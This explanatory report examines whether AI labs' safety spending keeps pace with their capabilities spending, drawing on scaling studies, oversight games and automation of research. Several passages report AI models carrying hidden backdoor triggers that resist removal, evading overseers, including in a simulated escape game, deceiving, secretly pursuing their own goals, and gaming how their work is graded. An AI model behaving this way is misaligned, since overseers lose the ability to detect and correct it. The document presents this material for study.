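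Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. A few experiments have measured something close to the exponent θβ/α by testing how much more safety training a larger model needs to reach the same standard.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, ran one such experiment on seven sizes of the openly available language model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Canale gave every size the same kind of corrective training and recorded how much each needed before a fault fell below a fixed rate, without loss of general ability. The faults were false answers, sycophancy (a tendency to agree with whatever view the user had stated), and a tendency to choose risky answers to questions about matters such as seeking power.

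Canale also reanalysed an experiment from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), which trained much smaller models to sort text correctly even when an attacker tampered with it. Canale worked out how much of this training each model needed to keep attacks from succeeding more than 10 percent of the time.

The next table treats model size as a stand-in for capabilities spending and compares Canale's exponents with the tipping point of 0.27.

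| Fault | Exponent | Change in safety compute when model size doubles | Safer lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −3% | Lab A |
| Risky stated preferences | 0.48 | +39% | Lab B |
| Vulnerability to tampering | 0.60 | +52% | Lab B |
| Sycophancy | 0.83 | +78% | Lab B |

All four exponents are below 1, although the data on sycophancy are too noisy to rule out a value of 1 or slightly more. An exponent below 1 means that a larger model needs a smaller fraction of its compute for safety. Canale describes this as scaling helping, and it implies that a lab would become safer if it grew while keeping its safety share constant. Lab B is still safer on three of the four faults, because Lab A's size doesn't make up for its much lower share of 5 percent.

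The one result in Lab A's favour is fragile, because larger models started with fewer false answers and so needed a smaller reduction. When Canale measured how much training it took to halve each model's own starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose to 0.57, well within the range that favours Lab B.

Other details of the data also count against the large lab. The exponents rose with model size, reaching 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky preferences in models of 7 billion parameters and up. Canale proves that this pattern appears whenever a fault is a mixture of several problems that grow at different rates, since the fastest-growing one eventually dominates. In that case, measurements on small models underestimate the compute needed to correct large ones. The measurements also count only the compute for training. Finding the faults takes more, and for the larger models evaluation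 took between 45 and 71 percent of the total chip time.

The case for Lab A is stronger than the table suggests, because model size is an imperfect stand-in for capabilities spending. A lab that doubles a model's size often doubles its training data too, and so uses four times the compute. If the cost of correction depended only on size, the exponents measured against compute would be half as large. The exponent for risky preferences would then be 0.24, which slightly favours Lab A, while those for tampering (0.30) and sycophancy (0.42) would still favour Lab B.

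Canale's last test concerned faults that nobody knows about. Five models were given a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase would trigger. When the trainer knew the phrase, between 128 and 256 training examples removed the behaviour from every model. When the trainer didn't know the phrase, 4,096 examples failed to remove the behaviour from four of the five. In the formula, α was close to zero for those four models, so extra safety spending of that kind achieved almost nothing. Lab A's 50 units would be no better than Lab B's 20 against such a fault unless some of the money went into finding it.

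### Tasks where θ differs

Safety also depends on whether people and trusted AI systems can supervise a more capable one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with four games in which one model tried to get past another acting as its overseer. They rated each model's general ability and its skill in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, then calculated how often a weaker overseer would succeed if it could work through a chain of intermediate models. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the overseer would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game, but only 9.4 percent of the time in a simulated escape from a company.

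Capability also helped the two sides by different amounts. In the debate game, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters gained almost nothing, which resembles a θ of zero or less. In a game about finding hidden flaws in software, capability helped the side hiding the flaws more than the side looking for them, as it would with a positive θ. A lab's overall θ would therefore depend on which kinds of supervision it used, and the lab could lower θ by choosing methods in which the overseer gains more from capability.

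Some effects of scale help safety. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) covers models of up to 14 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before they answer. On problems too long to solve without written steps, the larger models' answers followed those steps more consistently, which makes the reasoning more useful to someone monitoring it. On shorter problems, a capable model may work out the answer regardless of what it writes, so this benefit could shrink as models improve.

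The kind of compute also matters. According to *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), larger training runs had given models little or no protection against attacks designed to trick them, unless developers trained specifically against those attacks. Letting a model use more compute while answering made it more robust and also improved its ordinary performance. Because this compute serves both safety and capabilities, it doesn't fit a formula that counts each unit as one or the other.

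Anthropic has described a case in which capability outweighed better safety work. In April 2026 it gave a limited group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged to be the best-aligned model it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. The model showed less than half as much deception-related behaviour as the previous one, but its rare failures did more damage, and people gave it more freedom and checked its work less closely. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though the company's monitoring had improved.

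This is good evidence that θ is above zero, at least if θ includes how people use a more capable model. It also shows a weakness in Canale's measurements, which hold the rate of a fault constant even though the same rate can do more harm in a stronger model. It doesn't show whether θ is above the threshold of α/β, because Anthropic hasn't published how its safety and capabilities spending changed from one model to the next. Later in 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but this is weaker evidence about θ because Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after several incidents in cybersecurity tests.

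### Are the labs equally productive?

The comparison gave Labs A and B the same constants, but real labs' constants probably differ. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effect of training compute on scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning from the effects of release date and developer. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Efficiency also varied within companies, with a 41-fold gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles.

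Differences of that size could change the answer. At θ = 1, the two labs would be equally safe if Lab B used its capabilities compute about 13 times as efficiently as Lab A. Lab B's models would then be much closer to Lab A's in performance, but Lab B would still have only 20 units of safety spending. A small lab that is unusually good at building capable models is therefore less safe than its budget suggests. However, Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, so a lab as small as Lab B would struggle to close the gap through efficiency alone.

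Differences in the productivity of safety work could matter just as much. At θ = 1, Lab A would match Lab B if its safety work were 3.6 times as productive, perhaps because it had better researchers or stronger models to study. Mertens and colleagues measured only capability, so their results don't show whether gaps of that size exist in safety work.

In their data, ten times as much training compute added 0.79 to the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which implies a β of roughly 0.34 if those odds measure performance. With α still at 0.5 and θ at 1, Lab A's odds would be 0.48 of Lab B's, rather than 0.28. But θ would probably change too, because its value also depends on how one measures performance. If a new scale halves β, it doubles θ, so the product θβ stays the same. β and θ affect a lab's safety only through that product, so an estimate of β alone can't settle the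 comparison.

### Is a smooth power law justified?

The formula assumes that α, β and θ stay the same from a budget of 20 units to one of 1,000. This assumption has some support for capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the relationship between compute and performance has held across six orders of magnitude, but warns that such laws describe patterns in past data and may break down at larger scales. The evidence on safety covers a much narrower range. Canale's longest series of models spans two and a half orders of magnitude, and the exponents changed within that range. Engels and colleagues expect their curves to be flat at both ends, because a model may be too weak to play a game at all or may already play it perfectly.

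Choosing a different formula can also settle much of the comparison in advance. In Gan's model, the speed at which a lab learns about safety depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half rises with the square root of the share. Applied literally to Labs A and B, the equation implies that Lab B learns 1.9 times as fast as Lab A while spending less than half as much on safety. But Gan designed the equation to follow one lab through a takeoff period, not to compare labs of different sizes, and assumed its square roots rather than estimating them.

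Sudden changes are also a problem for any smooth curve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If a dangerous ability appears only above a certain level of performance, Lab A will probably reach that level first, and safety methods that worked on its earlier models may fail there. Lab B could get good results at its own scale for years without learning whether its methods would still work above that level.

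## When is the total amount of safety work what counts?

The formula for safety odds included only each lab's own safety work. But one lab's research can make another lab's models safer, so it also matters how much each lab adds to what everyone knows. A large lab that spends 5 percent on safety can contribute more than a small lab that spends 40 percent. This argument is strongest for research that labs can publish, check and apply to stronger models. It is much weaker for testing and monitoring, which every lab has to repeat, and for research that takes years however many people work on it.

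### The fixed-amount argument

Jan Leike, who later helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, gave a simple version of the argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He imagines a solution to the alignment problem that would work for AI systems of any capability. Finding it costs X dollars, and humanity can raise at most Y dollars before it is too late. All that matters then is whether Y is greater than X, so safety's share of a lab's budget is irrelevant. Unless X and Y are close, doing the research more cheaply mostly saves money.

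This argument favours large labs if the amount of work needed is roughly the same however capable AI becomes, other labs can use the results, and money can buy the work in time.

Suppose all of this holds, the solution takes 240 units of work, and the world will need it in five years. If the budgets of Labs A and B are annual, Lab A would produce the solution in 4.8 years at 50 units a year. Lab B would take 12 years at 20 units a year, even though its safety share is eight times as high. A small change in safety share also matters more at the larger lab. Raising the share by one percentage point adds 10 units a year at Lab A but only half a unit at Lab B.

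### Is the amount of work fixed?

Some technical problems have lasting solutions. Cotton-Barratt calls these once-and-done problems and gives the example of fire-resistant building materials, which work even in buildings much larger than the materials' inventors had in mind. Computer security is an ongoing problem, because each advance in computing creates new openings for attackers. Many problems are a mixture of the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but using them still reduces efficiency slightly every time.

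Leike also considers a case between these two, in which each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work. A lab's total safety spending then depends on how many generations it builds, and safety's share of spending can fall without any loss of safety. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost between 5 and 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. Most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size. If the same work had been enough for a model that cost ten times as much to develop, the figure would have been between 0.5 and 2 percent, and someone looking only at the share would have thought OpenAI had become much less careful.

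Leike doesn't expect this to last. Once models can do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, techniques that rely on people's ratings will stop working, and researchers will have to develop new ones. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, also rejects the idea that alignment needs only one clever idea. Barak thinks researchers need ways to turn more compute into models that follow instructions better, are more honest and are easier to monitor, and that finding them will take many rounds of experiments.

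### Shared knowledge and repeated work

Even if researchers could solve the central problem once, a lab would still have to test every new model and watch over every use of it. A lab's safety bill therefore has three parts:

safety spending = general research + (cost of testing a model × number of models) + (cost of safeguards per unit of use × amount of use)

Only general research produces knowledge that other labs can use without paying for it again. The amount of testing grows with the number of models a lab releases, and the work on safeguards grows with the number of customers it has.

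In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes both kinds of repeated cost. He writes that Anthropic's reports on the risks of each new model often run to hundreds of pages and take a lot of work before release, and that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of the cost of serving some models.

If classifiers had cost that much for every model throughout 2025, Anthropic would have spent about $135 million on them, based on Epoch AI's estimate of what the company spent to serve customers. That is more than half of the roughly $250 million that safety research would have cost at 6 percent of R&D compute. Anthropic probably spent less than $135 million, because it introduced these classifiers only in the middle of that year and not every model needed them.

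Dean and Larsen include the same effect in their proposal for slowing AI development. When their example company moves compute from capabilities research to customers, the share of compute serving customers grows from about a fifth to about half, and the share for classifiers grows from 4 to 11 percent.

Repeated work can use up most of a large lab's advantage. Suppose Labs A and B both use new money to start serving customers and keep their safety budgets at 50 and 20 units. Each model costs 2 units to test, and safeguards use 5 percent of the compute that serves customers.

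| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | 50 | 20 |
| Testing new models | 10 (five models) | 2 (one model) |
| Safeguards | 20 (400 units of customer compute) | 1 (20 units) |
| Left for general research | 20 | 17 |

Lab A spends two and a half times as much on safety but does only slightly more research that could help anyone else. If its customer business doubled and its safety budget stayed at 50 units, safeguards would take 40 and testing 10, leaving nothing for general research.

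### Can other labs use the results?

Some safety research is easy to share. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for training methods to correct ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. They tested the methods on small models from several developers. They also published their code and benchmarks, so any lab can try the methods and pay only for the computing.

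Leike argues that labs should share alignment research freely because everyone benefits when AI is better aligned. But evidence about safety can contain commercial secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but other researchers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

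Competitors also have to adopt what they learn. Leike thinks that in a competitive market, customers might leave a lab whose alignment methods made its models even 10 percent more expensive to use. Amodei worries that companies will remove classifiers to save money, and points out that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices. A published method therefore does the most good when it is cheap to use or when a rule requires every competing lab to use it.

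These conditions could reverse the ranking in the last table. If Lab A published half of its general research and Lab B published all of it, Lab A would contribute 10 units to common knowledge and Lab B 17.

### Research that money can't hurry

Nate Soares, a longtime alignment theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to counting total effort at all. *A note about differential technological development* responds to researchers who defend dual-use work on the grounds that it produces perhaps two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress. Soares thinks most such trades do more harm than good, because some alignment research has to happen in sequence and AI progress leaves less time for it.

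Soares illustrates this with an imaginary alignment problem that takes 1,000 person-years to solve. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each, so 180 researchers could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. Suppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, is 26 years away. A project that completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings AGI two years closer would make alignment fail, because it leaves 24 years for work that takes 25. The project would still look very worthwhile, because it completes 90% of the total work.

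Soares thinks studying how current models behave is mostly parallel work, since many people can make observations at once. Developing the right concepts is mostly sequential. In mathematics and physics, a field has sometimes needed a new generation, trained in an imperfect framework, to see that framework's flaws. Hiring more leading researchers may not help much either if each starts a new line of work rather than speeding up an existing one, though more lines of work do raise the chance that one of them can be finished quickly.

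People replying to Soares's note debate how much of the work is sequential. One points out that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up a great deal when a country puts more people on it, as in wartime. Another answers that alignment isn't yet a well-defined engineering problem, and that large teams will help once somebody has worked out what to build. A third suggests that practical alignment methods, without a complete theory, might be enough for AI at about human level. People could then use that AI to help align the next one, as long as the methods stayed ahead of capabilities.

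Soares's objection also depends on whether capabilities research has its own sequential part. If it does, a project that speeds up only the parallel part wouldn't bring AGI any closer, and much of the objection to it would fail. The objection is strongest if developers can reach AGI by enlarging current systems while alignment still needs new concepts.

### Can AI do the research faster?

AI might also shorten the sequential part. If AI systems were as good as the best alignment researchers and thought 100 times as fast, a sequence of ideas that would take people 25 years could take them three months, plus the time for any experiments that couldn't be sped up. Spending more money would then have nearly the same effect as having more time.

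Chen and colleagues show this happening for a limited kind of problem. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and building on one another's results. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had submitted one, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so a run of five cost at most about $960. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

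The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Even so, the result is strong evidence that money can now buy a good deal of safety research on faults that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults of this kind.

Much of alignment research is harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps researchers judge whether the next is secretly pursuing its own goals. The researchers can't release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they must rely on indirect tests and decide how much these reveal. People often make systematic errors in such judgements, and agents trained to win human approval may make the mistakes that people miss.

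Spending more doesn't necessarily correct these mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with the same training will tend to make related errors, so a large number of studies may provide much less evidence than it seems to. If n studies are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent studies. With a correlation of 0.2, ten studies are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under five. A lab could multiply its research a hundredfold and gain less than one and a half independent studies.

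AI is also speeding up capabilities research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI. If capabilities research went twice as fast all the way to AGI, Soares's 26 years would become 13, and the 25 years of sequential alignment work would have to go almost twice as fast to finish in time.

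### Adding up units of progress

Soares's example also shows why a ratio of alignment to capabilities progress can mislead. The ratio makes sense in a simple model where each kind of progress is a single running total. Suppose dangerous AI arrives once the world has done C units of capabilities research, and it is safe if the world has done A units of alignment research by then. The world normally does R units of alignment research for every unit of capabilities research. A new project adds a units of alignment and c units of capabilities. When dangerous AI arrives, total alignment research will be

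R(C − c) + a = RC + (a − Rc)

The project therefore helps if a/c is greater than R. If the world does 0.05 units of alignment research for each unit of capabilities research, a project that produces two is well worth doing.

This calculation assumes that any unit of alignment research can replace any other. In Soares's example, the 900 parallel person-years can't replace even one year of the sequential work, so the gain in a doesn't supply the work that decides the outcome. The model also assumes that the world's ratio is fixed, although a project that makes AI more profitable could draw more money into capabilities research.

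The fixed-amount argument depends on the same kind of addition. Labs A and B do 70 units of useful work a year between them only if they work on different parts of the problem. If Lab B repeats experiments that Lab A has kept secret, the useful total is 50.

### How the requirement changes with capability

In Cotton-Barratt's more general picture, the amount of safety work needed can depend on how capable AI has become. How hard the requirement is to meet depends on how high it rises relative to capabilities spending, how suddenly it rises, how long it stays high, and where it settles. Cotton-Barratt thinks competing developers could fairly easily pay for safety if it never took more than 0.1 percent of what they spent on capabilities, but would need very strong coordination if it at some point took 1,000 times as much as capabilities.

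The next table gives an imaginary example, with spending added up from the start of the technology.

| Total capabilities spending so far | Total safety spending needed | Safety as a percentage of capabilities | New safety spending needed per 100 units of new capabilities spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 200 | 80 | 40% | 70 |
| 400 | 90 | 22.5% | 5 |
| 800 | 90 | 11% | 0 |

Developers who always spent 10 percent as much on safety as on capabilities would be safe at first. They would have only 20 of the 80 units of safety work they needed at the second stage, and would still be short at the last. Developers who always spent 40 percent would be safe at every stage but finish with 320 units when 90 were enough. Once developers had done the 90 units, neither the share nor further spending would matter.

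The amount of safety spending needed also changes as AI does more of the research. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, argues that it rises if developers automate capabilities research first and falls if they automate safety research first. Suppose AI makes each dollar of capabilities research ten times as productive and each dollar of safety research twice as productive. To keep the same balance between the two kinds of progress, developers would have to spend five times as much on safety per dollar of capabilities spending as before.

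IT之家 reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was leading about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure doesn't separate safety work from capabilities work, so it doesn't show which is gaining more from automation.

Cotton-Barratt expects the greatest need for safety work when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at research and strategy. Before that period, AI has few ways to cause a global catastrophe by itself. Long after it, AI systems will probably have already worked out general methods for aligning stronger ones. During the period itself, developers may automate capabilities research well before safety research, partly because capabilities are easier to measure. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident about this, and suspects that the advantage of easy measurement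 will fade as AI gets better at judging research directly.

### Does work on today's models carry over?

The fixed-amount argument also needs early research to remain useful. Cotton-Barratt notes that old safety work may lose relevance if a new kind of AI replaces the current one. Suppose Lab A adds 50 units of research in each generation and a fraction r of what it knew still applies to the next. Its useful knowledge then approaches a limit of

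50 / (1 − r)

If half carries over each time, the limit is 100 units, so Lab A never reaches the 240 units in the earlier example. It can reach 240 only if more than about 79 percent carries over.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that safety research carries over to larger and more capable models. Their agents' best methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those used to develop the methods. In another test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, that version came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. These results cover known faults and modest differences in capability, and they don't show that the methods would work on a model able to hide its behaviour from the tests.

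Some researchers accept that risk and still think ordinary research is worth doing. One person who replied to *PSA: almost nobody is working on alignment* sees a real chance that current methods will fail when AI starts to improve itself very quickly, but thinks it's a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help. That progress could at least make the AI systems that do later safety research more trustworthy.

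Barak thinks alignment is already improving as models become more capable, including in how well they follow their developers' written specifications. Models also show little sign of scheming together, so developers can use some of them to monitor others instead of relying only on people. But he thinks the improvement is too slow for the higher stakes, because models can still be dishonest, exploit flaws in how their work is graded, and fail under deliberate attack. These are Barak's intuitions, and his title calls the graphs "fake", but they fit Anthropic's finding that its best-aligned model was also probably its riskiest.

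Barak accepts that AI can help with the necessary experiments but doesn't think the world can wait for it to solve alignment. In the meantime, companies will keep giving AI more consequential work, including research on making AI more capable.

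## Does rising capabilities spending raise risk when safety's share stays constant?

A lab that holds safety at 5 percent of its budget while the budget quadruples does four times as much safety work and four times as much capabilities work. The added capabilities spending makes a catastrophe more likely only if it speeds up AI progress and faster progress is dangerous. There is good evidence that spending speeds up progress, although people disagree about how much spending matters compared with AI's own help in research. Whether faster progress raises risk depends largely on how safety researchers learn. In Gan's model, doubling a lab's compute at constant shares raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 82 percent. If safety learning instead grew with the amount of safety compute, the same doubling could lower that probability.

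### What the money buys

Most capabilities spending goes on compute, but the amount of compute a dollar buys changes over time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so a lab with a flat budget can still add compute. In 2026, however, demand pushed up the hourly price of AI chips by about 30 percent. A lab renting by the hour at those prices would have had to spend that much more to keep the same compute.

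Compute then has to turn into capability. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes the usual way of thinking about this. In her account, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model's capability depends on its effective compute, which is the product of two things:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

A compute multiplier is an improved method that gets more out of the same chips. If a lab trains with four times as much compute as last year, and its methods are 3.5 times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 14-fold.

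Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, more than training compute, has driven the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said many of them used far less. Outsiders who tried to judge Claude's capability from the size of its training runs therefore often started with compute estimates that were too high.

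This seems to conflict with the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. But their data end in March 2025, and they compared different models, while Kaplan describes one company's progress over time.

Kaplan also writes that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Capabilities spending pays for algorithmic progress, since labs have to buy the chips, people and data behind each new method, even though that progress doesn't show up in the size of a training run.

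### Can anyone separate methods from compute?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. An effect this large makes sense only if algorithmic progress itself depends on compute. The paper tests the theory on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, the length of task a model could handle rose with training compute along roughly the same line. This supports the part of the theory about training but not the part about research.

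Estimates of this kind could change by close to a factor of ten if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Epoch AI also suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested that suspicion. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year, which is well below the estimate of 3.5-fold a year.

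Part of the gap may come from model size, because some improvements in method help large training runs much more than small ones. Patel and Han used up to 10^19 operations, about a ten-millionth of 10^26. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves only about 10 percent in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A lab that discovers the design and then buys more chips will record a large algorithmic gain, even though the design was of little use before the lab had those chips.

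Davidson thinks the resulting error is small when a lab measures its progress every few months. In another invented example, a lab triples its training compute in a year and calculates that its methods became about 3.3 times as efficient. If it had kept compute constant, the figure would have been 2.5, so about a quarter of the measured gain depended on the extra compute.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

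In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. These figures are unusually direct evidence on the pace of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

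gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation for this than AI speeding up its own development. In *gw's Shortform*, gw argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of unused room to scale up. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

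According to gw, OpenAI's spending rose for two years with little effect on pretraining loss, and then the effect appeared within months. Annual spending would have been a poor guide to its pretraining progress in any of those years, even if it was a reasonable guide over the whole period.

Loss isn't the same as capability either. Kaplan points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and work as assistants. Broad indexes of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis METR put forward in December to explain this. It holds that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a better predictor of text may not do proportionally better on tests. METR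 had reviewed this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual research.

### AI's help or more research compute?

Anthropic's own acceleration raises a similar problem. METR estimated it at about twofold and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the case for acceleration rests partly on models Anthropic hasn't released. Someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace.

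If METR is right, AI must be helping researchers a great deal. Effective compute depends on training compute and compute multipliers, and METR is confident that training compute hasn't grown faster than before. Cotra calculates that compute multipliers must therefore be improving two and a half to three times as fast as before, or two to three times allowing for doubt about METR's figures. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so if labour and experiments matter equally, their work would have to go four to nine times as fast to produce that improvement. Cotra's own guess is around ten times, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

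Tadepalli thinks this gives AI too much of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but a lab also uses compute for experiments. Tadepalli starts from Greenblatt's equation:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, so the lab has a strong reason to double its research compute. If it does, progress doubles, with AI contributing a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra compute a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. Measured this way, AI's direct contribution is 55 percent of the acceleration that METR attributes to it. AI's share of the total therefore falls from 80 percent to 44 percent, and research compute accounts for 36 percent.

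The argument depends on Anthropic having increased its research compute by as much as would be optimal under the equation. If chips were too scarce or expensive for that, AI deserves more of the credit than the argument gives it. Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, which is weaker evidence than a record of its research compute would be.

Both accounts could also be attributing to AI progress that had another cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist compares Anthropic's acceleration with an earlier one at OpenAI. OpenAI's pace of progress on a public index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning to make models reason before they answer. Nobody attributed that to AI doing research, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's pace doubled once, in late 2025,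 so it may have got the same benefit later. If so, the pace may not double again. The comparison is plausible given the public record, but METR based its 80 percent partly on internal evidence that outsiders can't see.

For risk, whether a lab's pace follows its spending matters more than who gets the credit for the progress. In Gan's model, speed rises with the square root of research compute, so a lab that doubles its research compute moves about 41 percent faster. If AI's help alone doubled a lab's pace, the effect would equal that of quadrupling its research compute. Rising capabilities spending is therefore good evidence that a lab is moving faster, but weak evidence of how much faster, and a lab with flat spending may be speeding up too.

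### Gan's hazard equation

A faster pace changes the risk in several ways at once, and Gan's model keeps track of them. Gan applies it to a single lab's compute and Gan to competing labs, with the same equation for hazard in words:

hazard = [state risk at the current capability + step risk × speed] × e^(−safety knowledge)

The equation multiplies step risk by speed because each capability gain carries its own risk, and a faster lab makes more gains each month. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of risk.

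The model measures capability on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. The speed of progress depends on the compute used for capabilities research and on how capable the AI doing the research already is. With the same compute, research at the end goes ten times as fast as at the start. In the baseline, the lab takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only three more to reach the end.

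Safety knowledge starts at zero and grows by 0.086 a month when the lab puts 5 percent of its compute into safety. A year of research adds 1.03, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. If the lab pauses capabilities research, speed drops to zero and step risk stops. State risk continues, but it falls by about 8 percent a month as safety researchers learn more.

These are the baseline assumptions:

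| Quantity | Baseline value |
|---|---|
| Compute for capabilities research, safety and customers | 50%, 5% and 45% |
| Growth of total compute | Doubles every six months |
| Takeoff period | 18 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% |
| State risk's part of the cumulative hazard | Half |
| Hazard in the last three months | Three quarters of the total |

The model assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, matching OpenAI's growth. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's worked example to set the length of the takeoff period, the 75 percent, and the growth rate of safety knowledge. At that rate, a 12-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent. Because the model assumes that delay helps, its results aren't evidence that it does. They can show how much delay would help for a particular change in spending, and what would eliminate the benefit.

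### Halving capabilities research

Suppose the lab cuts capabilities research from 50 to 25 percent of its compute and uses the freed compute to serve customers. Safety stays at 5 percent. At any given capability and date, research runs at 71 percent of its former speed, because speed scales with the square root of research compute. The takeoff period grows from 18 months to 22.1. The delay is fairly short because total compute keeps doubling, so the slower lab has more chips when it reaches the later, harder capability levels.

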